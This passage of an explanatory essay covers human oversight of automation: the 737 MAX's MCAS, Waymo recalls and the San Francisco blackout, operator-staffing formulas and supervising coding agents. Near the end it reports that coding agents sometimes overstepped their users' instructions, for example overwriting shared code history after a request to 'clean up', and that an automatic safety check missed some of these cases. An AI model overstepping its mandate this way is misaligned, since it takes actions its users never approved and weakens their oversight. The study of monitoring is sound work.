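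In principle, the pilots could override MCAS, because two switches between the seats would have cut power to the motor it was using. A different crew had saved the same aircraft that way the day before. But the pilots had to work out that they needed the switches while several warnings were going off, and they had no indication that a function they had never heard of was pushing the nose down. On older 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped the automatic system from pushing the nose down. On the MAX, MCAS bypassed that safeguard, so pilots could not stop it with a reaction they might have relied on.

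Telling pilots about MCAS did not prevent a second crash. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator sent airlines instructions for dealing with it. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing the same fault cut the power to the motor that MCAS controlled, but they were flying too fast to turn the backup wheel by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

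The redesigned version compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. Not repeating an action that someone has undone is useful well beyond aircraft. When an operator has undone a machine's action two or three times, the most likely explanation is that one of them is badly mistaken. The software should treat this as evidence of a problem, stop if stopping is safe, and show the operator what the action was meant to do.

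### Choosing who has the last word

The simplest rule is fixed priority, in which the same party always wins. Everyone can learn it beforehand, and nobody has to negotiate during an emergency. It is a good choice when mixing two plans is worse than following either, as at Überlingen. But the favoured party also wins when it is wrong, so the designer needs strong evidence that this is rare. Aviation's rule is backed by such evidence and still allows exceptions. A warning that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground takes priority over an order to avoid another aircraft.

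Priority can also depend on the situation. The assistant's judgement might take priority on what a handwritten sign means, and the car's on whether a cyclist is in the way. This uses each party where it is stronger, but it requires them to agree on what kind of situation they are in, which is often what they disagree about. The car in Austin had to identify the vehicle as a school bus before it could apply any rule about school buses.

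Software can get such priorities wrong without any person being involved, by following a sensible rule when another should take precedence. The cars in the December 2025 recall prioritized keeping out of the bus's way over staying stopped for it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo vehicles in another recall drove at speed into motorway construction zones, either because they didn't recognize the zones or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

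A third approach is to always take the safer action. In Austin, the car would have waited if either it or the assistant had found the signals on. The wait is usually short, since the bus will eventually turn off its signals and leave. This rule works well when one of the actions is easy to reverse, as it was here, because the car could stop waiting at any time but couldn't undo driving past the bus.

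It doesn't help when neither action is clearly safer. A crew with a faulty sensor may not know whether to push the aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall or pull it up to avoid hitting the ground. Even stopping a car isn't always safe. The Honda that the Ford hit in San Antonio had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway.

Most systems will need all three rules for different decisions, and the designer has to assign them before an urgent decision comes up. For a robotaxi, a reasonable starting point is to let anyone stop the car where stopping is safe, and to require both the car and the assistant to agree before it leaves a place where it stopped for people. The car should keep control of collision avoidance, because no assistant can answer in time.

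### Directions from people outside the team

Police officers and road workers also have authority over a robotaxi, but they have no screen for answering its questions. They direct traffic with their hands, lights, cones and vehicles.

On 6 November 2026, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were making a traffic break on a motorway in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police make a traffic break by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can pass while others clear debris or an accident ahead. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Hogan had found his first traffic break confusing, but he guessed what the police wanted without needing to know the manoeuvre's name, so he slowed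 down and stayed behind them.

The day before, three Waymos had driven into a closed construction area on another motorway nearby. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from every motorway in the state on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo suspended paid motorway rides in all its markets the same day. The company continued testing on motorways with specialists behind the wheel.

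Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed motorway lanes. Rivers counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which injured anyone. Waymo had no repair ready, so it has temporarily stopped the cars from taking motorway trips.

The other recall concerns junctions where a person is directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, then briefly lost sight of the officer and didn't stay stopped. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

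A traffic light shows its instruction continuously, so a car can check it at any time. An officer's raised hand is a single event, but the instruction lasts until the officer changes it. The car therefore has to remember who told it to stop and what would release it, and stay stopped if a lorry blocks its view of the officer. But the car can't wait for ever, because the officer may have left. After a minute or so without seeing anyone, it could ask a remote assistant, provided that the question includes the original order. Without that order, an assistant who sees an empty junction would naturally answer that it is clear.

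Hogan also asks what a car should do when the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. Treating "stop" and "go" differently solves part of this problem. A car can safely obey almost anyone who tells it to stop in a quiet street, because a prank only delays the passenger by a minute. It needs much better evidence before it obeys someone who tells it to cross on red, and should still check for other traffic. When a power cut puts out the traffic lights, as in San Francisco, a car this cautious might wait a long time or overwhelm the assistants with questions.

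Some directions from outsiders concern whether the cars should be running at all. In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were on the road, and Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo's chief safety officer said he was confident that its cars behaved better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman cites a rough calculation that they were perhaps ten times worse. The public figures don't settle who is right, but Koopman's proposal doesn't depend on the answer. He suggests something like the penalty points on a driver's licence, so that repeated violations would automatically force a company to stand down and the decision would no longer rest with the company alone.

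### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it is behaving abnormally
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
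- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The measures must suit the system's risks, its independence and the setting in which people use it. A separate article requires the organization using the system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to those classed as high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI under the laws that already govern those vehicles.

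Most of Article 14 assumes that the machine is wrong and the person can correct it. Its requirements would have helped the pilots of the 737 MAX, who couldn't understand what the software was doing or easily stop it. They offer less protection in a case like Austin, where the machine had stopped correctly and the person's answer made it continue, because even a working override will carry out a person's mistakes.

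The Act deals with the person's mistakes more directly in one case, when a system identifies somebody from a distance by their face or another physical feature. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm the same one only once in 10,000 false matches. A second checker who has already seen the first one's "yes" will catch fewer mistakes than one who hasn't.

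## Deciding how many systems one person can supervise

An assistant studying one car's question can't answer another's. Clearer questions and second checkers prevent mistakes but take staff time, so a company that adopts them needs more people or fewer cars. To work out how many cars each assistant can supervise, the company can start from a formula researchers developed for small ground robots.

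### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. Each robot goes through one period of neglect and one of interaction, over and over, and needs the person only during the interaction. The share of the person's time that one robot takes up is therefore:

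interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

Fan-out is the number of robots that would fill all of the person's time, which is the same fraction turned upside down:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a delivery robot can travel for 20 minutes by itself and then needs 1 minute of help, its fan-out is 20/1 + 1, or 21. While the operator helps one robot, the other 20 are traveling, and the next one stops just as she finishes.

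In practice, two robots may stop in the same minute, and one then has to wait. The operator in this example also has no free time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, the operator could look after 14 robots.

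A designer can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two are connected. A robot that follows elaborate instructions may run longer unattended, but if the instructions take long enough to write, the operator gains nothing. A slower robot also has a longer neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it gets less done.

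### Adding the waits

The one minute of help in the example is only part of the interaction time. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, relearning its situation, working out what to do, and giving the command. A company that times its operators on a robot they have been watching will miss most of the time spent on the first two steps. If the operator needs another minute to find out where the robot is and what it has already tried, interaction time doubles and fan-out falls from 21 to 11.

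Cummings and Mitchell add the time a robot spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another one or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot waits two minutes on average, the result is 20/(2 + 2) + 1, or 6, although the robots are as capable as they were when the result was 21.

This version of the formula is rough. It counts the time a robot spends waiting as the operator's time, even though she may be helping another robot. Waiting time also depends on the number of robots, so a wait measured with four robots doesn't reliably predict the wait with twelve. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction, and it is most useful for comparing two designs.

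### Fan-out in experiments

Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving people 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counting how many were moving at a time. The task was to find ten targets in a maze. Early participants collected their fee without trying very hard, so the researchers switched to races between eight people with cash prizes. The average number of moving robots depended on the robot, the maze and the screen:

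| What the robot does at an obstacle | Obstacles in 35% of the maze | Obstacles in 22% of the maze | 35%, with a smaller screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way round it | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Smarter robots raised fan-out, as the formula predicts. Fewer obstacles also raised it, from 5.1 to 9.1 for the best robots with the same controls. A company that measures fan-out in a quiet suburb therefore can't assume it will be the same in a city centre, or in that suburb during a snowstorm.

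The researchers first tried to measure neglect time by timing how long a robot kept going on its own. The figures were far too high, because in practice people stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get round an obstacle. Timing the gaps between actual interventions worked better. Even those gaps may be too long for real robots, since the simulated ones never crashed and people had little reason to watch them closely.

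Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air-defence sites. The drones flew themselves, and the operator changed their routes when the mission changed. Drones waited 35 seconds on average when they had to queue, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed help. Including these waits in the fan-out formula lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

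The smallest drop, 36%, came with software that armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are uncertain. The researchers also assumed that an operator who did nothing while a drone needed help was unaware of it, so they would have counted someone who was thinking as unaware. Still, the unnoticed drones waited so much longer than the queuing ones that a good alert might have helped more than faster controls. In other simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, one person controlled anywhere from 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles, and these ranges are too wide to give a designer a standard number. The six pilots who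 tested the building-inspection display had a limit of five to ten drones, which is within the aircraft range.

### Sharing a pool of operators

When a robotaxi sends a question, the question joins a queue and the first free assistant takes it, so nobody has to notice that the car has stopped. The company then needs to know how long the queue will be, a problem telephone companies faced a century ago with callers waiting for a line.

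The standard answer is the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish mathematician Agner Erlang. Suppose requests arrive at random at a rate of *r* a minute, and each takes an operator *s* minutes on average. The load, *a* = *rs*, is the number of operators whom the work would keep constantly busy. With *c* operators, the chance that a request has to wait is:

*P* = *X* / (1 + *a* + *a*<sup>2</sup>/2! + … + *a*<sup>*c*−1</sup>/(*c*−1)! + *X*), where *X* = (*a*<sup>*c*</sup>/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*)

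The average wait, counting the requests that don't wait at all, is:

*W* = *P* × *s* / (*c* − *a*)

The term *c* − *a* is the spare capacity, and as it shrinks towards zero the wait grows without limit. With ten operators and one minute per request, the formula gives these results:

| Load | Requests a minute | Share that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 41% | 12 seconds |
| 90% | 9 | 67% | 40 seconds |
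| 95% | 9.5 | 83% | 99 seconds |

Keeping operators busy 95% of the time instead of 80% lets them handle only one and a half more requests a minute, but it makes the average wait eight times as long. Their idle time keeps the queue short, though a manager who sees them idle for a fifth of their shift may want to give them more cars.

Sharing a queue greatly shortens waits. If each of the ten operators had a separate fleet and an 80% load, the average wait would be four minutes instead of 12 seconds, because one operator could be idle while another had five cars waiting. But with a shared queue, whoever answers has to work out the situation from scratch. If that adds ten seconds to each one-minute request, the load on the shared pool rises from 80% to 93%, and the average wait from 12 seconds to 81.

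All of this assumes that requests are independent, so that one car's request doesn't make another's more likely. That is reasonable for double-parked vans and badly placed cones, but wrong when a storm, a faulty software update or a power cut makes hundreds of cars request the same help within minutes. Once requests arrive faster than the operators can answer them, the formula has no solution, and the queue grows until the requests slow down.

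### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including about 130,000 homes and businesses. Traffic lights went dark, and the city advised people to stay home. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

The cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits until somebody answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new. They had worked in smaller power cuts.

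They worked in this one too for several hours. Some lights were out from about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars, but only because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and assistants fell behind. Cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer, some with their hazard lights flashing. One resident told Fortune that five stood at the junction outside his flat and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

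The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but there were only 829 cars, so the figure must count stops. A Waymo spokesperson confirmed to The Voice of San Francisco that some cars stopped more than once. The company says the total also includes stops in ordinary traffic jams. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to move the rest by hand, at least 63 in all.

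At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of its staff spent 53 minutes on hold. At a hearing in March, Waymo blamed the hotline delays on the surge in requests from cars.

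At a regulatory conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to give the number of stopped cars and called it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo published the number three weeks later. At the March hearing, it still wouldn't say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

The backlog may not be the whole explanation. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't get an answer even when assistants are free. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises this possibility and two others. The cars might have rejected the assistants' advice, or the company might have managed the queue so badly that delays caused more delays.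 Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so a car whose question had been answered would still be stuck until somebody dealt with the car in front. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, and outsiders don't have the data to check it.

### When a backlog starts

Waymo's February 2026 figures of 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles allow a rough calculation. It uses invented handling times and request rates, since companies withhold the real request rates.

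Suppose each car sends one question an hour, and an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer it. The fleet then sends 50 questions a minute. The 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute, so about 25 are busy at any moment and there is practically no queue. A backlog starts when the average car sends more than one question every 21 minutes.

Now suppose the power fails in one city. The 800 cars there start sending the assistants a question after every five minutes of driving, while the other 2,200 send questions at the same rate as before. Questions arrive at 197 a minute, 57 more than the assistants can answer, so the queue at first grows by about 57 cars a minute.

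The queue stops growing because a car that is waiting for an answer can't reach the next dark signal and request help again. Within about a quarter of an hour, it settles at around 300 cars, each waiting a little over two minutes. About 75 of those cars are in other cities, where the lights are working, but they have to wait because they share their assistants with the city that has lost power.

A two-minute wait would be tolerable, but the handling time is unlikely to stay at 30 seconds, because assistants have to make sense of jammed junctions and cars blocking each other. If each question takes a minute, the wait rises to nearly 14 minutes, and well over half of the 800 cars in the dark city are standing still. This is the sort of spiral Smith describes, in which a modest overload produces stopped cars, the stopped cars make every question harder, and the overload gets worse.

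As a fleet grows, each car can ask for help less often unless the company adds assistants. The recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 Waymo vehicles, and Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reports that the company plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. If Waymo still had 70 assistants, a backlog would form with 4,488 cars when the average car asked more than once every 32 minutes. With 20,000 cars, the limit would be about one question per car every two hours and 20 minutes.

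### Shortening the queue

In the example, adding 30 assistants would be just enough to keep up with the blackout, as long as the handling time stayed at 30 seconds. On a normal day they would have nothing to do, since 45 of the existing 70 are already idle at any moment. Training people who have other jobs and calling on them when needed would be cheaper, but they would have to start almost at once because the queue forms within minutes. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor who led the March hearing, wants Waymo to be able to expand to a much larger workforce in an emergency. He pointed out that state law requires an answer within 30 seconds, and the city had waited 50 minutes.

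Triage means answering the most harmful cases first. If 30 of the 300 waiting cars are blocking an ambulance or a junction, the assistants could get to those 30 within about 13 seconds instead of two minutes. The other 270 would wait only slightly longer. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, argue that systems like these need software that directs people to the right task in time. For robotaxis, that software has to track which car is blocking what, and it can't treat each car as a separate case. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system. The hotline for emergency crews should have its own staff, so that a surge of requests from the cars can't delay the crews' calls.

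Reducing the number of questions works surprisingly well. If the cars in the dark city sent questions every ten minutes instead of every five, the total would drop to 117 a minute, and with 70 assistants the queue would almost disappear. But some of the questions removed may have been preventing accidents. A company can check how often the assistant's answer changed what the car did. Even if assistants confirmed the car's plan in 999 cases out of 1,000, the check may be worth keeping at a busy junction, though not at a quiet one.

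A better option in a blackout is to answer the part of the question that all the cars share just once. Waymo can now mark a region as having no power. Cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" about each dark signal, Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the example, that one message would remove nearly three-quarters of the questions.

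But a mistake in that message would also reach every car. If the instruction were wrong at one junction in 100, perhaps because a police officer was directing traffic there, 7,000 crossings would include about 70 mistakes. The message should therefore include only what is true across the whole region, such as "The power is out, so treat dark signals as four-way stops." Each car still has to check what is in front of it before it goes.

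The last option is to take cars off the road before the queue grows too long. In the example, parking about 290 of the 800 cars would bring the questions back to a level the assistants could manage. Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Waymo's Sam Cooper said at the hearing that the company had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The power company had also underestimated how long the lights would be out.

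Cooper's reason is fair, because people needed transport that evening and trains weren't stopping at every station. But a company can stop accepting new passengers and still finish the trips in progress. It also helps to set the trigger beforehand, such as an average wait of 30 seconds, so that nobody has to judge during a crisis whether things will improve. Waymo now has an automatic alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark signals. On 20 December, nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. In the example, the queue reaches its full length in a quarter of that time.

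These remedies work best in combination. A regional message handles the questions that have a common answer, which frees the assistants to help the cars that are really stuck, and triage determines which of those to help first. If the message doesn't reduce the queue within a few minutes, the company can start parking cars. Adding staff is the slowest and most expensive remedy, but the only one that helps when every car has a different problem, as after an earthquake.

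### What a high ratio shows

Companies and their critics draw opposite conclusions from the figure of 70 assistants for 3,000 cars. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* takes it as support for Waymo's claim that its software does nearly all the driving. If all 3,000 cars were on the road and every assistant were always busy, each car would get at most 84 seconds of attention an hour, which is too little for a person to drive it through a city. Waymo has also argued that its customer support staffing will vary as its cars become able to handle more by themselves, and that the regulator shouldn't set fixed response times for that support.

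Critics reply that the ratio only describes ordinary conditions. Koopman blamed an "operational management failure" during the blackout rather than the cars' software, because Waymo couldn't cope with so many requests at once. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Cummings, who had published the formula that includes waiting times 17 years earlier, told Insurance Journal that the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

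Both sides can be right, since a fleet can be very capable on average and still stop all at once. As cars improve, a company that staffs for the average needs fewer assistants per car, so the same power cut produces a larger surge of requests for help relative to the staff available. Staffing for the worst hour is safer, but taken literally, it would mean paying hundreds of people to be on standby for a rare event such as an earthquake.

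The number of people needed in the worst hour depends on what a car does while it waits for help. A long queue mainly delays the passengers if the car can pull over to the kerb, but every minute matters if it stops in the middle of a junction. Smith suggests that a car shouldn't count as level 4, the industry's category for cars that can reach a safe state without a person's help, if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. A company whose cars can reliably get out of the way could defend a ratio of one assistant to several hundred cars. Evidence from December 2025 suggests that Waymo's cars could not yet reliably get out of the way at junctions where the traffic lights were out.

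To settle this, a regulator would need to know not only the ratio but also how many requests came in during the busiest hour so far, how long the slowest 1% waited, and where the cars were stopped at the time. The same figures would help anyone with a smaller fleet, including an engineer running several coding agents, notice a growing queue before it becomes a backlog.

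## Supervising software agents that work for hours

An engineer running several coding agents has a queue of questions to answer, as a robotaxi assistant does. The assistant can answer by looking at the street, but the engineer usually sees an agent's work after the fact, as a written record of a long chain of file edits and commands.

An agent's record grows faster than its supervisor can read it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, each user instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that much takes ten minutes at a normal speed of about 240 words a minute, and a typical session has four such rounds.

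Errors also surface late. A car's wrong turn is visible at once, but an agent that misreads a date format in its third step may complete the next fifty without any sign of a problem. The mistake appears when a test fails, or weeks later when a customer gets the wrong invoice. If an agent got 99% of its steps right and never corrected a mistake, it would finish 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Real agents do better because they run tests and fix much of what they get wrong.

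In some ways the engineer's job is easier than the assistant's. She can stop an agent without blocking a road, and she can usually undo its work, because programmers keep earlier versions of their files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible.

### How long the tasks have become

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

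METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected a modelling problem that had inflated recent results by up to 20%. A 50% horizon means the model fails at half the tasks of that length.

The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent spends working. Anthropic found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR's tests involve no human help and have no real consequences, whereas users at work interrupt the agent and it stops to ask them questions.

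Software agents often need human help even on long tasks that they complete successfully, so a success rate alone doesn't show how much people had to intervene. In September 2026, OpenAI said that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

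### When to step in

The engineer can step in at four points, and each has its own costs:

| When she steps in | Interruptions | What she is likely to miss | Rework after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each command | Dozens or hundreds a day | A dangerous command among many safe ones | Little, if she catches it |
| When the agent proposes a plan | One or two per task | Mistakes in carrying out the plan | Little if the plan was at fault, otherwise a lot |
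| When the agent asks | A few, at times she doesn't choose | Mistakes the agent hasn't detected | Everything built on the mistake |
| When the work is finished | None | Faults buried in a large change | Possibly the whole task |

Claude Code originally asked users to approve every command, which may be less safe than it looks. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many users also avoid the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off.

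A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

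Anthropic tested the same commands on an automatic check, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that the check had allowed, so blocking every command that either one stopped would have blocked 943.

The comparison supports a product that Anthropic was launching, and the testers weren't working on their own code. People would probably look harder if their own files were at risk. But the testers would have had to be several times more careful to match the check.

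### Two hundred prompts a day

Suppose an engineer gets 200 prompts in one long session every day, and two of them are dangerous. At ten seconds each, the prompts take 33 minutes a day, plus the time she needs to get back to her work. Suppose also that she catches 17% of the dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, which averages 8%. Over a year of 250 working days, she stops about 40 of the 500 dangerous commands and approves the other 460.

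An automatic check that blocks 89% lets about 55 through, which may be optimistic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions. At that rate, 85 would get through, though with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, or about one a day in this example.

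In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic accepts that the check may be a step backwards for someone who actually reads every prompt, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

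Even if fewer prompts kept the engineer as alert as the testers were at the start, she would catch only 85 of the 500. The remaining prompts also have to look different from the routine ones and state the consequence, such as "Deletes 2,000 customer records. There is no backup." Claude Code takes a step in this direction. When the check blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to proceed, and the user has to step in only if that fails or the blocks continue.

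### Plans, questions and finished work

Users scrutinize plans much more closely than commands. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. A plan is short, arrives before any work is done, and concerns something the user has opinions about. Some rejections are probably matters of taste, so the figure doesn't show that people catch 39% of bad plans. But people do seem to engage more with plans. In Anthropic's analysis of sessions, they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

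Approving a plan can't catch mistakes in carrying it out or account for facts the agent discovers halfway through, so the agent needs a way to come back with questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches.

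Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, put the agent in charge of the whole task and had it call on the person as it would call on software. The agent could do this when the person was better at something, knew something it didn't, or had the authority to decide. When booking travel, for example, it might ask the person to judge whether a hotel looks pleasant, say whether a passenger hates early flights, or agree to spend another £200. Tang and colleagues tested this with 32 people planning trips or outlining stories, and report better results than when the person led. The tasks took 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens over several hours.

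An agent that doesn't detect its own mistake won't ask about it, so somebody still has to look at the work. How often depends on what a check costs and how much work is lost when the agent goes wrong. Let *c* be the time a check takes, *m* the average working time between serious mistakes, and *T* the time between checks. A mistake wastes half an interval on average, so the cost per hour of agent work is roughly:

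*c*/*T* + *T*/(2*m*)

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*cm*). If a check takes 6 minutes and the agent makes a serious mistake every ten hours, the engineer should check about every 85 minutes. If a wasted hour of the agent's time matters a quarter as much as an hour of hers, the interval doubles to nearly three hours. The formula applies only if she finds the mistake whenever she checks, so a glance at a progress bar doesn't count.

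As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Over a similar range, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring. That is plausible, but an agent that runs freely also gives its user more to interrupt, and the figures don't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed.

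### Running several agents at once

While one agent works, an engineer can start another. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at a research organization who regularly did this. Most ran two to four agents at a time. They lost track of which window held which task, and often came back to find that an agent had been waiting for an answer. One developer said that when two agents edited the same part of the code, sorting out the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after the other.

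Long and colleagues built a tool that shows, before the work starts, which tasks depend on each other or involve the same files, and suggests an order for doing them. While the agents run, it logs what they do and displays a card for each task, which blinks when an agent needs an answer.

The researchers tested ParallelPilot on 16 developers from the same company, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer worked on two small projects, each with six tasks, using the tool for one project and not the other, and had 20 minutes per project. They varied the order and which project each developer did with the tool.

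| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant. With 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement, but these results still contrast sharply with the other rows. Developers knew much better when an agent needed their help, but they didn't feel much more able to fix the problem.

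Their comments suggest a reason. Some had previously kept track of the work by switching between windows and reconstructing what each agent had done, which was tedious but kept their knowledge of the code fresh. One said that using the dashboard meant "giving up my internal representation", the running mental picture that Bainbridge's plant operators lost. The dashboard showed that an agent had stopped, but not whether its approach was sound.

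The study also didn't require participants to review the code or combine the agents' changes, which is the slowest part of the job, so the 63% gain in speed applies only to producing the work. Supervising one more agent this way raises an engineer's fan-out only if she can also check what that agent produces.

### Review becomes the bottleneck

In most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before merging it into the main code. Agents speed up writing the change but not the colleague's review of it.

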